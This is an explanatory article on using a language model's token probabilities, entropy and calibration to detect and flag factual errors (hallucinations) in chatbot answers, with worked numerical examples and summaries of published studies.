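# Token-level confidence as a sign of factual errors in chatbot answers, and its use to correct text while it is being written

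## How a chatbot assigns probabilities to words, and what counts as a factual error

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Before writing each piece, the network computes a probability for every piece that could come next. Researchers have tried to use these probabilities to flag possible errors, because a statement may be false if the chatbot gave a low probability to the name, date or number it wrote. A fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported is called a hallucination.

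The main appeal of using token probabilities to detect errors is that they require almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates them in order to write. By contrast, conventional fact-checking can split one sentence into tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and further calls to a model, as Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*.

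### From the text so far to the next token

A chatbot writes in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits, or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe generation as a loop. The network takes in the text so far, including the user's question and any part of the answer already written, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the loop.

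Their example is the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" "Charles" might get the highest probability, and once it has been written, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next token. Each token's probability therefore depends on the tokens chosen before it, including any that were wrong.

Softmax raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

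Here $z_i$ is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called temperature, which we set to 1 for now. For a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Their sum is 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

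The simplest way to pick a token is to take the most probable one every time, which is called greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin note that it produces generic and often repetitive text, so most systems sample instead, drawing each token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Sampling would pick C about one time in eleven. If C begins a wrong name, the error is partly due to chance.

Temperature controls how often the chatbot picks a token other than the most probable one. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 doubles them to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (they don't add up to 1 because of rounding). A temperature of 2 flattens the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the tokens never changes, but a token's probability can cross a fixed threshold. A system that flags tokens with a probability below 0.75 would flag A at temperature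 1 and pass it at temperature 0.5, although the network computed the same logits.

### Log-probability and entropy

Software usually stores the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called the log-probability or "logprob". At temperature 1, the logprobs of A, B and C are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. More probable tokens have logprobs closer to zero. Raising e to the power of the logprob gives the probability back, as *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) explains for the logprobs that OpenAI and DeepSeek provide to programmers. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes tiny, so it is more convenient to add the logprobs.

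A token's probability concerns only the token that the model wrote. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all the candidates:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For three tokens, the maximum is 1.10. The toy distribution has an entropy of 0.83 at temperature 1 and 0.44 at temperature 0.5. Pesaranghader and Li (2026) give a more realistic example in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*. After "The Bank of Canada is expected to", a model might assign 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold", for an entropy of about 0.90.

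Token probability and entropy can disagree. If sampling draws C from the toy distribution, the token probability is 0.09, low enough to be suspicious, but the entropy is 0.83, the same as if it had drawn A. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are across all the candidate tokens, so it doesn't depend on which one is drawn.

Calculating entropy also requires the whole distribution, which an outsider may not get. A common workaround treats all the unseen tokens as a single "other" token, which lowers the result. In the toy case, merging B and C cuts the entropy from 0.83 to 0.64. *Certain but not Probable?* uses this workaround and says its entropy values are probably slight underestimates.

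### A probability of words

The 0.6 on "raise" is the probability that the text continues with that token, not the probability that the Bank of Canada will raise interest rates. The two probabilities often rise and fall together because of how models learn, but the softmax formula does not require this.

Wording is the most obvious reason that the probability of a chatbot's words can differ from the probability that its claim is true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, observe that when a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability. If a model has ten equally likely ways to word a well-known fact, each wording gets a probability of only 0.1.

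Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, use the example of a biography to distinguish three ways the probability may spread over several tokens. The sentence could turn to different subjects, such as the year someone graduated or the field they studied. The tokens may be synonyms, such as "art" and "painting", or they may be rival facts, such as "painting", "acting" and "sculpture". Only a spread over rival facts bears on truth. Entropy does not distinguish between the three because it is calculated from the probabilities alone, regardless of what the tokens mean. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.90 whether the tokens are "raise", "cut" and "hold" or "big", "large" and "huge". *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) states the same limitation in statistical terms: entropy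 over next tokens does not separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that lets a model vary its phrasing.

A token's probability also depends on the form of the text. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured five recent open models on mathematics and science problems and found that the models predicted digits, symbols and punctuation with more certainty on average than word-like tokens. Later pieces of a word scored higher than its first piece, probably because the first piece settles which word it is. A surname may therefore have a low probability only at its opening letters. The finding about digits is harder to apply to dates in a biography, because many digits in a worked calculation repeat or follow from earlier ones.

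### Errors about the world and errors about a document

A statement that is "false or has no support" can be wrong about the world, or it can depart from a text the user supplied, such as an article to summarise. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) calls the first a factuality hallucination and the second a faithfulness hallucination, and either can occur without the other.

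*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations from factual errors. In one example, a user supplies a document claiming that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where, according to the document, they took place. A model that answers "Paris" has stated a truth but contradicted its source, which the paper calls an intrinsic hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination is one that is inconsistent with the training data, such as a description of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. The paper also describes a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Games. That answer was false by late 2024, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it agreed with the model's training data.

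Older work defines "extrinsic" differently. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), a hallucination is extrinsic if it adds something to the summary that a reader could not infer from the article, whether or not it is true. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries in that study contained intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous.

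From here on, "hallucination" means a factual error about the world unless the text mentions a supplied document. This includes the Tokyo answer, since it misleads a reader as much as an invention would. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) includes a test set, RAGTruth, in which a correct statement counts as hallucinated if the supplied passage does not support it. A poor score on RAGTruth therefore does not necessarily mean that a detector fails to spot falsehoods.

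### Earlier use in translation and summarisation

Using a model's own probabilities to measure its confidence predates chatbots. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice in machine translation back to 2004. For neural systems, the researchers averaged the logprobs or the entropies over a sentence, and compared these and related scores with human ratings in six language pairs. The best of these measures rivalled quality estimators that other researchers had trained on large sets of human judgements.

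Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied outright hallucinations in machine translation. In one, a German complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm became an English sentence about a hotel near the train station. Professional translators labelled 3,415 translations and found 294 hallucinations. The average logprob per token detected them better than any other method that works without a reference translation, and about as well as a leading method that needs one. But the researchers classed mistranslated names and dates, the mistakes that matter most in a chatbot's answer, as ordinary errors rather than hallucinations.

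*Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) used 500 news summaries in which annotators had marked unsupported spans. For the summarisation model BART, entropy averaged 3.115 at the first token of an unsupported span and 2.390 at supported tokens. This difference in averages does not show how well entropy would separate individual unsupported tokens from supported ones. The researchers' system nevertheless used entropy during generation, changing its rule for scoring the next token whenever entropy passed a set level.

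### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a chatbot writes ten statements, each containing a year that is a single token, and a fact-checker finds six true and four false.

| Probability of the year | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | true | true | false | true | true | true | false | true | false | false |

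A detector needs a threshold, the score at which it treats an item as suspect. If it flags every year with a probability below 0.75, it flags five statements, three of which are false.

- Precision is the share of flagged statements that are errors: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of true statements that it flags: 2 of 6, or 33%.

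A threshold of 0.45 would raise precision to 100% and lower the false positive rate to zero, but recall would drop to 50%. The false statement at 0.94 is a confident error, and a threshold high enough to catch it would also flag four of the six true statements.

Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. With the same recall and false positive rate, but only 4 false statements in 100, the detector flags 3 errors and 32 true statements, so its precision falls to 9%. Precision measured on a test set full of errors is therefore a poor guide to precision on a chatbot that is usually right.

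The labels behind such figures also contain mistakes. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to label names, dates and citations as supported or not, and tested this method on passages with planted errors. It found 729 of the 904 errors (a recall of 80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error looks more suspect than a randomly chosen correct item, with ties counting as half. The ten statements form 24 pairs of one false and one true statement. The false statement has the lower probability in 19 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

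A confidence score can have a high AUROC even if it doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues construct a case with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten get a score of one. Only one answer to the hard question is right, and all ten get a score of zero. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers because the easy question has both higher scores and more right answers. Within either question it is 0.5, because all ten answers have the same score.

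Calibration asks whether the probabilities are right as numbers. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. To measure the shortfall, they sort predictions into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

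where $n_m$ is the size of group m, n the total number of predictions, $\text{acc}_m$ the share correct in the group and $\text{conf}_m$ its average confidence. Guo and colleagues use confidence intervals of equal width; Lin and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each group, which suits a small example better. The five most probable years average 0.94 and 80% of their statements are true, a gap of 0.14. The other five average 0.50 with 40% true, a gap of 0.10. The calibration error is the mean of the two gaps, 0.12.

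Ranking and calibration are separate properties. Halving every probability in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.79 but doubles the calibration error to 0.24. A system that only underlines doubtful dates would still work if someone reset its threshold, but a system that tells its reader "70% sure" would be misleading.

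## Why a model's probabilities can track truth, and what training does to them

Softmax turns any set of scores into numbers that add up to 1, so any information those numbers carry about truth has to come from training. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train the base model to answer questions and follow instructions as an assistant. Pretraining tends to make the probabilities informative, but post-training tends to push them too high.

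### The penalty in pretraining

During pretraining, the network assigns probabilities to the next token of a passage and then incurs a penalty, called the loss, which depends on the token that the passage actually contains:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{actual next token})$$

The loss is 0 if the model assigned a probability of 1 to the token that actually came next in the training text, 0.69 if it assigned 0.5, and 4.61 if it assigned 0.01. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

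Suppose the training text contains many sentences about painters' birth years, including a group that the network cannot distinguish from one another. In 70% of this group the year is 1931, and in 30% it is 1932. If the network gives 1931 a probability of 0.7 and 1932 a probability of 0.3, its average loss is 0.61. Raising 1931 to 0.99 and lowering 1932 to 0.01 would more than double the loss to 1.39, because the loss is very high in the 30% of cases where the year is 1932. An even split gives a loss of 0.69. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the actual frequencies, 0.7 and 0.3.

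The same holds when the network has no information. For a birthday that could be any day of the year, spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates gives an average loss of 5.90. Putting a probability of 0.9 on one arbitrary date raises the average loss to 8.18. A base model that hasn't learned a date therefore does best by giving every candidate a low probability, so a low probability can be a sign of a guess.

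### Matching text and stating facts

The loss depends on what people wrote, whether or not it was true, so a model's probabilities can track truth only to the extent that its training text does. If 70% of the relevant texts repeat a misconception, the model gets the lowest loss by giving the misconception a probability of 0.7. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that its analysis does not distinguish the truth from what humans say.

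Even error-free text would not produce an error-free model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by using a base model as a classifier. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and half are random errors. The share of false statements that the model generates then has a lower bound:

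$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err_class is the share of test statements that the classifier gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the total that the training distribution gives to the same statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining.

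Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the classifier misclassifies 30% of birthday statements and δ is close to zero, at least 59% of the birthdays the model generates are false. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues also recover an earlier result that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

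Training lowers the probability a model gives to a date it doesn't know, but the model can still write one. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, sampling still produces one of them. That date is almost certainly wrong, but its probability is about 0.003.

### Early evidence from multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They drew questions from several collections, including BIG Bench, a large set of varied tasks, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. Each answer option had a letter, so the whole answer was a single token and the model could not split its probability between paraphrases. They measured calibration over all the options, right and wrong, divided into ten groups of equal size.

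The largest models were well calibrated. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples. It was good even on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were hard for the models.

But the question format mattered a great deal. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the text of an option instead of its letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model was biased against choosing it. Comparing listed options seems easier than judging whether any of them is right. However, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, except at extreme probabilities, where it was overconfident.

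Kadavath and colleagues also had the models judge their own answers. The probability a model put on "True", called P(True), was poorly calibrated without solved examples and reasonably calibrated with twenty. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers in general.

In an appendix, the researchers tested the average loss per token of the model's own answer, which is closer to the token-level signal. This loss is the average logprob with its sign reversed. Correct answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA tended to have a lower loss. The researchers also estimated entropy over whole answers by sampling 200 answers per question, and it was lower on average for trivia questions that the model got right. On programming problems, however, entropy became less useful as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs.

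The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems. The predictions did respond to evidence. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, adding the relevant Wikipedia article to the prompt raised the predicted chance of success from 18% to 78%.

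### Calibration over meanings

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of paraphrase, but chatbot users rarely ask them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied open questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The share of samples in the largest group is the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that among questions where this share is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

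Pretraining does not score meanings, so it is not obvious why this kind of calibration should appear. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by starting with a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. If the model reduced the probability of every wording of its favoured answer by the same factor, until their total was 0.6, and scaled up all the other answers to compensate, its average loss would fall by about 0.02 per question. A miscalibrated model can thus always lower its loss with a simple change of this kind. They also prove the reverse: if no such change would lower the loss, the model is calibrated.

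The rest of the argument is less certain and depends on pretraining finding any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. To make the change above, the network has to adjust its first token according to how likely its finished answer is to have each meaning. That adjustment is easy only if the network can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. This prediction doesn't require identifying the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove weaker versions of these steps and present the whole chain as a conjecture.

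The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, because the link between calibration and loss depends on the pretraining loss, and reinforcement learning instead trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high score. It also does not predict calibration when a model reasons step by step, because the model usually cannot predict its final answer before it has reasoned.

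Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

- **Base models answering directly.** Nearly all were well calibrated, whether they answered in a word or a full sentence. Unlike in the multiple-choice tests of 2022, size made little difference.
- **Post-trained models.** Many were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The researchers also compared three versions of one model, Mistral 7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, were better calibrated than a version that had also undergone direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
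- **Models reasoning step by step.** Base models that were calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once became miscalibrated when they reasoned first.

Another experiment tested the proposed cause. For each of five base models and three response styles, the researchers trained a small add-on to give immediately the answers that the full model would eventually give. Across these fifteen cases, calibration error was low where the add-on could reproduce the model's distribution of answers and higher where it could not, which was mainly when the model reasoned step by step.

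The theory applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised if a model were miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on it, but they showed their models the answer options.

This is indirect support for a detector that uses token probabilities. The share of 50 samples that give a particular answer is close to a token's probability when the answer is a single name and its first token identifies the name. In a long sentence, the two can differ widely.

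### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning could make models underconfident as well as overconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, base models were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but a substantial share of the 50 attempts gave a different answer. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder set of competition-style problems, so a single correction would not fix both errors.

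Reasoning also changes what the probability of a final answer means. If a chatbot has written that 3 × 14 = 52, the "52" in its concluding sentence is likely to have a high probability because it repeats the line above. Any low probability is more likely to appear at the earlier step where the mistake occurred. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that researchers should measure calibration over the entire reasoning trace, because checking only the final answer misses mistakes in the earlier steps.

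### How post-training sharpens the probabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early measurement of how post-training affects calibration. The report credits post-training with better results on measures of factuality, but its calibration curves show that the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model much less so. A model can thus become more accurate while its probabilities become less reliable estimates of how often it is right.

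Newer models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on MMLU questions in three conditions: the base model, the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's). The table gives the expected calibration error over all four answer options.

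| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training and the template together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and calibration error by about 16. Post-training itself caused most of the increase in calibration error. The effect varied widely by model. The larger Llama model's calibration worsened only a little, while the smaller Gemma model's probabilities became nearly useless as a measure of confidence.

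The chat template also affects how a model rates an answer it is asked to check. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) averaged 16 points higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn.

Reinforcement learning can sharpen probabilities because it usually rewards the answer a model gives, regardless of how the model spreads probability across the possible answers. Suppose that 1931 is the right answer to a question 60% of the time and 1932 is right 40% of the time, and that a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A model that writes 1931 with probability q, and 1932 otherwise, earns 0.4 + 0.2q on average. The best policy is therefore to write 1931 every time, whereas the pretraining loss would have kept q at 0.6.

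Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) sets out this objective, with a weight λ on the penalty. In the example, the policy that maximizes it multiplies the original odds of 0.6 to 0.4 by e^(0.2/λ). With λ at 0.1, the probability of 1931 rises from 0.60 to 0.92, although the evidence for it has not changed.

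Tomihari also measured the sharpening while training Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. The entropy of the response's first token fell steadily, and the model's responses became more alike. In Tomihari's explanation, the network represents different prompts in similar ways, so rewarding a token after one prompt also tends to raise its probability after others. Since the model generates its own training examples, the tokens it already favours get most of the reinforcement. The experiment used general instructions, such as describing a scene. The first token of a response is also rarely a fact, so the results are evidence of sharpening in general and don't measure confidence in names or dates.

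### Why chatbots guess

Post-training could in principle teach a chatbot to say "I don't know" when its probability is spread over many possible answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that has probability p of being right scores p points on average, so even guessing a birthday at random, which averages 1/365 of a point, scores higher than abstaining. If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would score higher than abstaining only when p was above 0.5.

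This argument explains why a chatbot states a doubtful date, but it does not imply that the chatbot gives the date a high probability. Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The variation suggests that the model's probability was spread over several dates, and a detector could use that spread.

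### Calibration and ranking

Overconfidence does not necessarily ruin a detector, because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated base model answers 400 questions, each with two possible answers, and always writes the more probable one. Post-training then sharpens its probabilities as much as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 would, without changing any answers.

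| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Probability, base model | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Probability after sharpening | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.996 |

The calibration error rises from 0 to 0.15, but the AUROC stays at 0.67 because the answers keep the same order. With a threshold of 0.75, the system flags 200 of the base model's answers and catches 70 of the 100 errors. After sharpening, the same threshold flags 100 answers and catches 40 errors. Raising the threshold to 0.94 restores the original result.

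Developers can also correct a model's probabilities after training. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature could not fix. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a base model as the reference for correcting a post-trained one. With Gemma 3 12B as the reference, the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

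However, sharpening does not always preserve the ranking of answers. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.50 and its only rival has the other 0.50, while an answer to another question has 0.45 and eleven rivals with 0.05 each. At a temperature of 0.4, the first answer stays at 0.50 but the second rises to 0.96. Their ranking has reversed, and changing the confidence threshold cannot restore it.

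The evidence on whether real post-training preserves the ranking is mixed. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) conclude that chat models' probabilities are miscalibrated but still predict correctness on multiple-choice questions. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a clear loss between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, an older open model. The AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.792 on TriviaQA and from 0.778 to 0.681 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. But the study measured how much 12 sampled answers differed in meaning, not token probabilities. Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question recovered about half of the chat model's loss.

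Even where the ranking holds, a threshold that suits one model may not suit another. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to US medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time when their average probability was 0.96. Answers from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Developers of newer models seldom publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anyone setting a threshold for one of these models has to measure its calibration on answers they have checked for correctness.

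## From token probabilities to a warning on a name, date or claim

Many low-probability tokens in a chatbot's answer are not factual errors. *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text about an American gymnast that reads "Caquatto was born in 1992". The year is right, but its probability was low because "born in" could also have been followed by a place, such as West Chester or Coral Springs. A choice between synonyms lowers a token's probability in the same way.

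A system that flags every improbable token therefore raises many false alarms. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) divided 157 ChatGPT biographies into 18,785 short units, such as "March 9, 1941", and scored each one with token probabilities from another model, Llama 3 8B. Of these units, 15% were false. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, this method flagged 74% of the false units, but only 18% of the units it flagged were false, little better than the 15% expected from flagging at random. The false positive rate was highest at the start of sentences, while errors were most common at the end, where 36% of the last six words were false, compared with 9% of the first six.

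### Combining the tokens of a span

A name or date often takes several tokens, so a detector has to combine their probabilities into one score for the span. Suppose a chatbot writes that a painter was born in 1816, when the correct year is 1815. It writes the year as two tokens. The first, "18", has a probability of 0.99, and a single other token has the remaining 0.01. The second, "16", has a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.38 for "15", 0.12 for "14" and 0.09 for "17".

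In the table, $p_j$ is the probability of the j-th token in the span, $H_j$ is the entropy at that step and n is the number of tokens.

| Score | Formula | Value for "1816" |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min_j p_j$ | 0.41 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j p_j$ | 0.70 |
| Product | $\prod_j p_j$ | 0.41 |
| Geometric mean (normalised product) | $\left(\prod_j p_j\right)^{1/n}$ | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \log p_j\right)$ | 1.57 |
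| Mean entropy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j H_j$ | 0.63 |
| Maximum entropy | $\max_j H_j$ | 1.20 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the minimum and the product flag the year, but the mean and the geometric mean do not. The 0.99 probability on "18" raises both averages, even though it carries little information about the exact year, since almost every year in the nineteenth century starts with those digits.

Some of these scores are equivalent. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the two always rank spans as equally suspect. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) scores a sentence by the highest negative log-probability among its tokens, which is the same as using the minimum probability (−log 0.41 is 0.89).

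The length of the span affects each score differently. The product shrinks with every token. A claim of 14 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a product of 0.49, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag it although no single token is doubtful. The minimum also tends to fall in longer spans. If one token in twenty is harmless but has a probability below 0.5, a claim of ten tokens has about a 40% chance of containing at least one such token. The geometric mean corrects for length, but it can hide a single doubtful token. If the "16" appeared among nine tokens with a probability of 0.99, the geometric mean would be 0.91.

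Where the doubt appears in the span also matters. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) measured AUROC separately for each position in a false span and found that the first token differs from later ones. If only the opening letters of a wrong surname have a low probability, averaging over the whole name dilutes that signal, while taking the minimum preserves it.

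Entropy has the same dilution problem. In preliminary tests, Fadeeva and colleagues found that the maximum entropy in a claim worked noticeably better as a score than the average. The first five scores in the table are easier to obtain because they require only the probabilities of the tokens the chatbot wrote.

### Scoring only names, dates and numbers

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to ignore tokens that are unlikely to contain a fact. Zhang and colleagues used spaCy, a standard language-processing program, to find 18 types of named entity (such as people, places, dates and organisations) and other nouns. Their detector averages the scores of these keywords only.

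Yeh and colleagues found that 36.2% of numbers and 30.9% of proper nouns in the ChatGPT biographies were false, compared with 11.7% of prepositions and similar words.

However, this filter removes only some of the harmless tokens. "1992" is a date, so it stays in the calculation even though its low probability came from a choice of topic. The filter can also miss errors, because a wrong verb such as "married" is not a keyword. Its results also depend on the software that labels the words. Zhang and colleagues report that spaCy could mislabel a television drama called "The Great Ambition" as an organisation, and that it has no categories for things like food and vehicles.

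### Claim-conditioned probability

A single token may be too small to have a meaning, while a whole answer may contain both true and false statements. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of methods for measuring a model's uncertainty, describes claims as a level between the two. Fadeeva and colleagues developed one of the main claim-level methods, claim-conditioned probability (CCP). It aims to measure only the model's uncertainty about which fact is right, ignoring uncertainty about topic and wording. It works in five steps.

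1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that each state one fact, and matches the words of each claim to the original text.
2. For every word in a claim, the system collects the most probable alternatives at that point, usually ten. It skips function words such as "in" and "the".
3. A natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that compares two texts, reads the claim up to that word with each alternative in place. It decides whether the new version entails the original, contradicts it or does neither.
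4. The system adds up the probabilities of the alternatives that keep the meaning, including the word itself, and divides by the total for those that keep or contradict it. Alternatives that do neither drop out.
5. It multiplies the results for all the words in the claim and highlights the claim if the product is too low. The researchers choose the threshold on separate validation data.

The fourth step is the important one:

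$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\sum_{\text{same meaning}} p_k}{\sum_{\text{same meaning}} p_k + \sum_{\text{contradicting}} p_k}$$

Three invented sentences show the effect.

| Text | Word written | Same meaning | Contradicting | Neither | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in | 1816 (0.41) | none | 1815 (0.38), 1814 (0.12), 1817 (0.09) | none | 0.41 |
| She died in | 1871 (0.45) | none | 1872 (0.05) | Paris (0.30), poverty (0.20) | 0.90 |
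| She married a | doctor (0.48) | physician (0.44) | lawyer (0.03) | wealthy (0.05) | 0.97 |

All three words have a probability below 0.5, so a threshold on token probability would flag all of them. CCP flags only the birth year, where the alternatives are conflicting dates.

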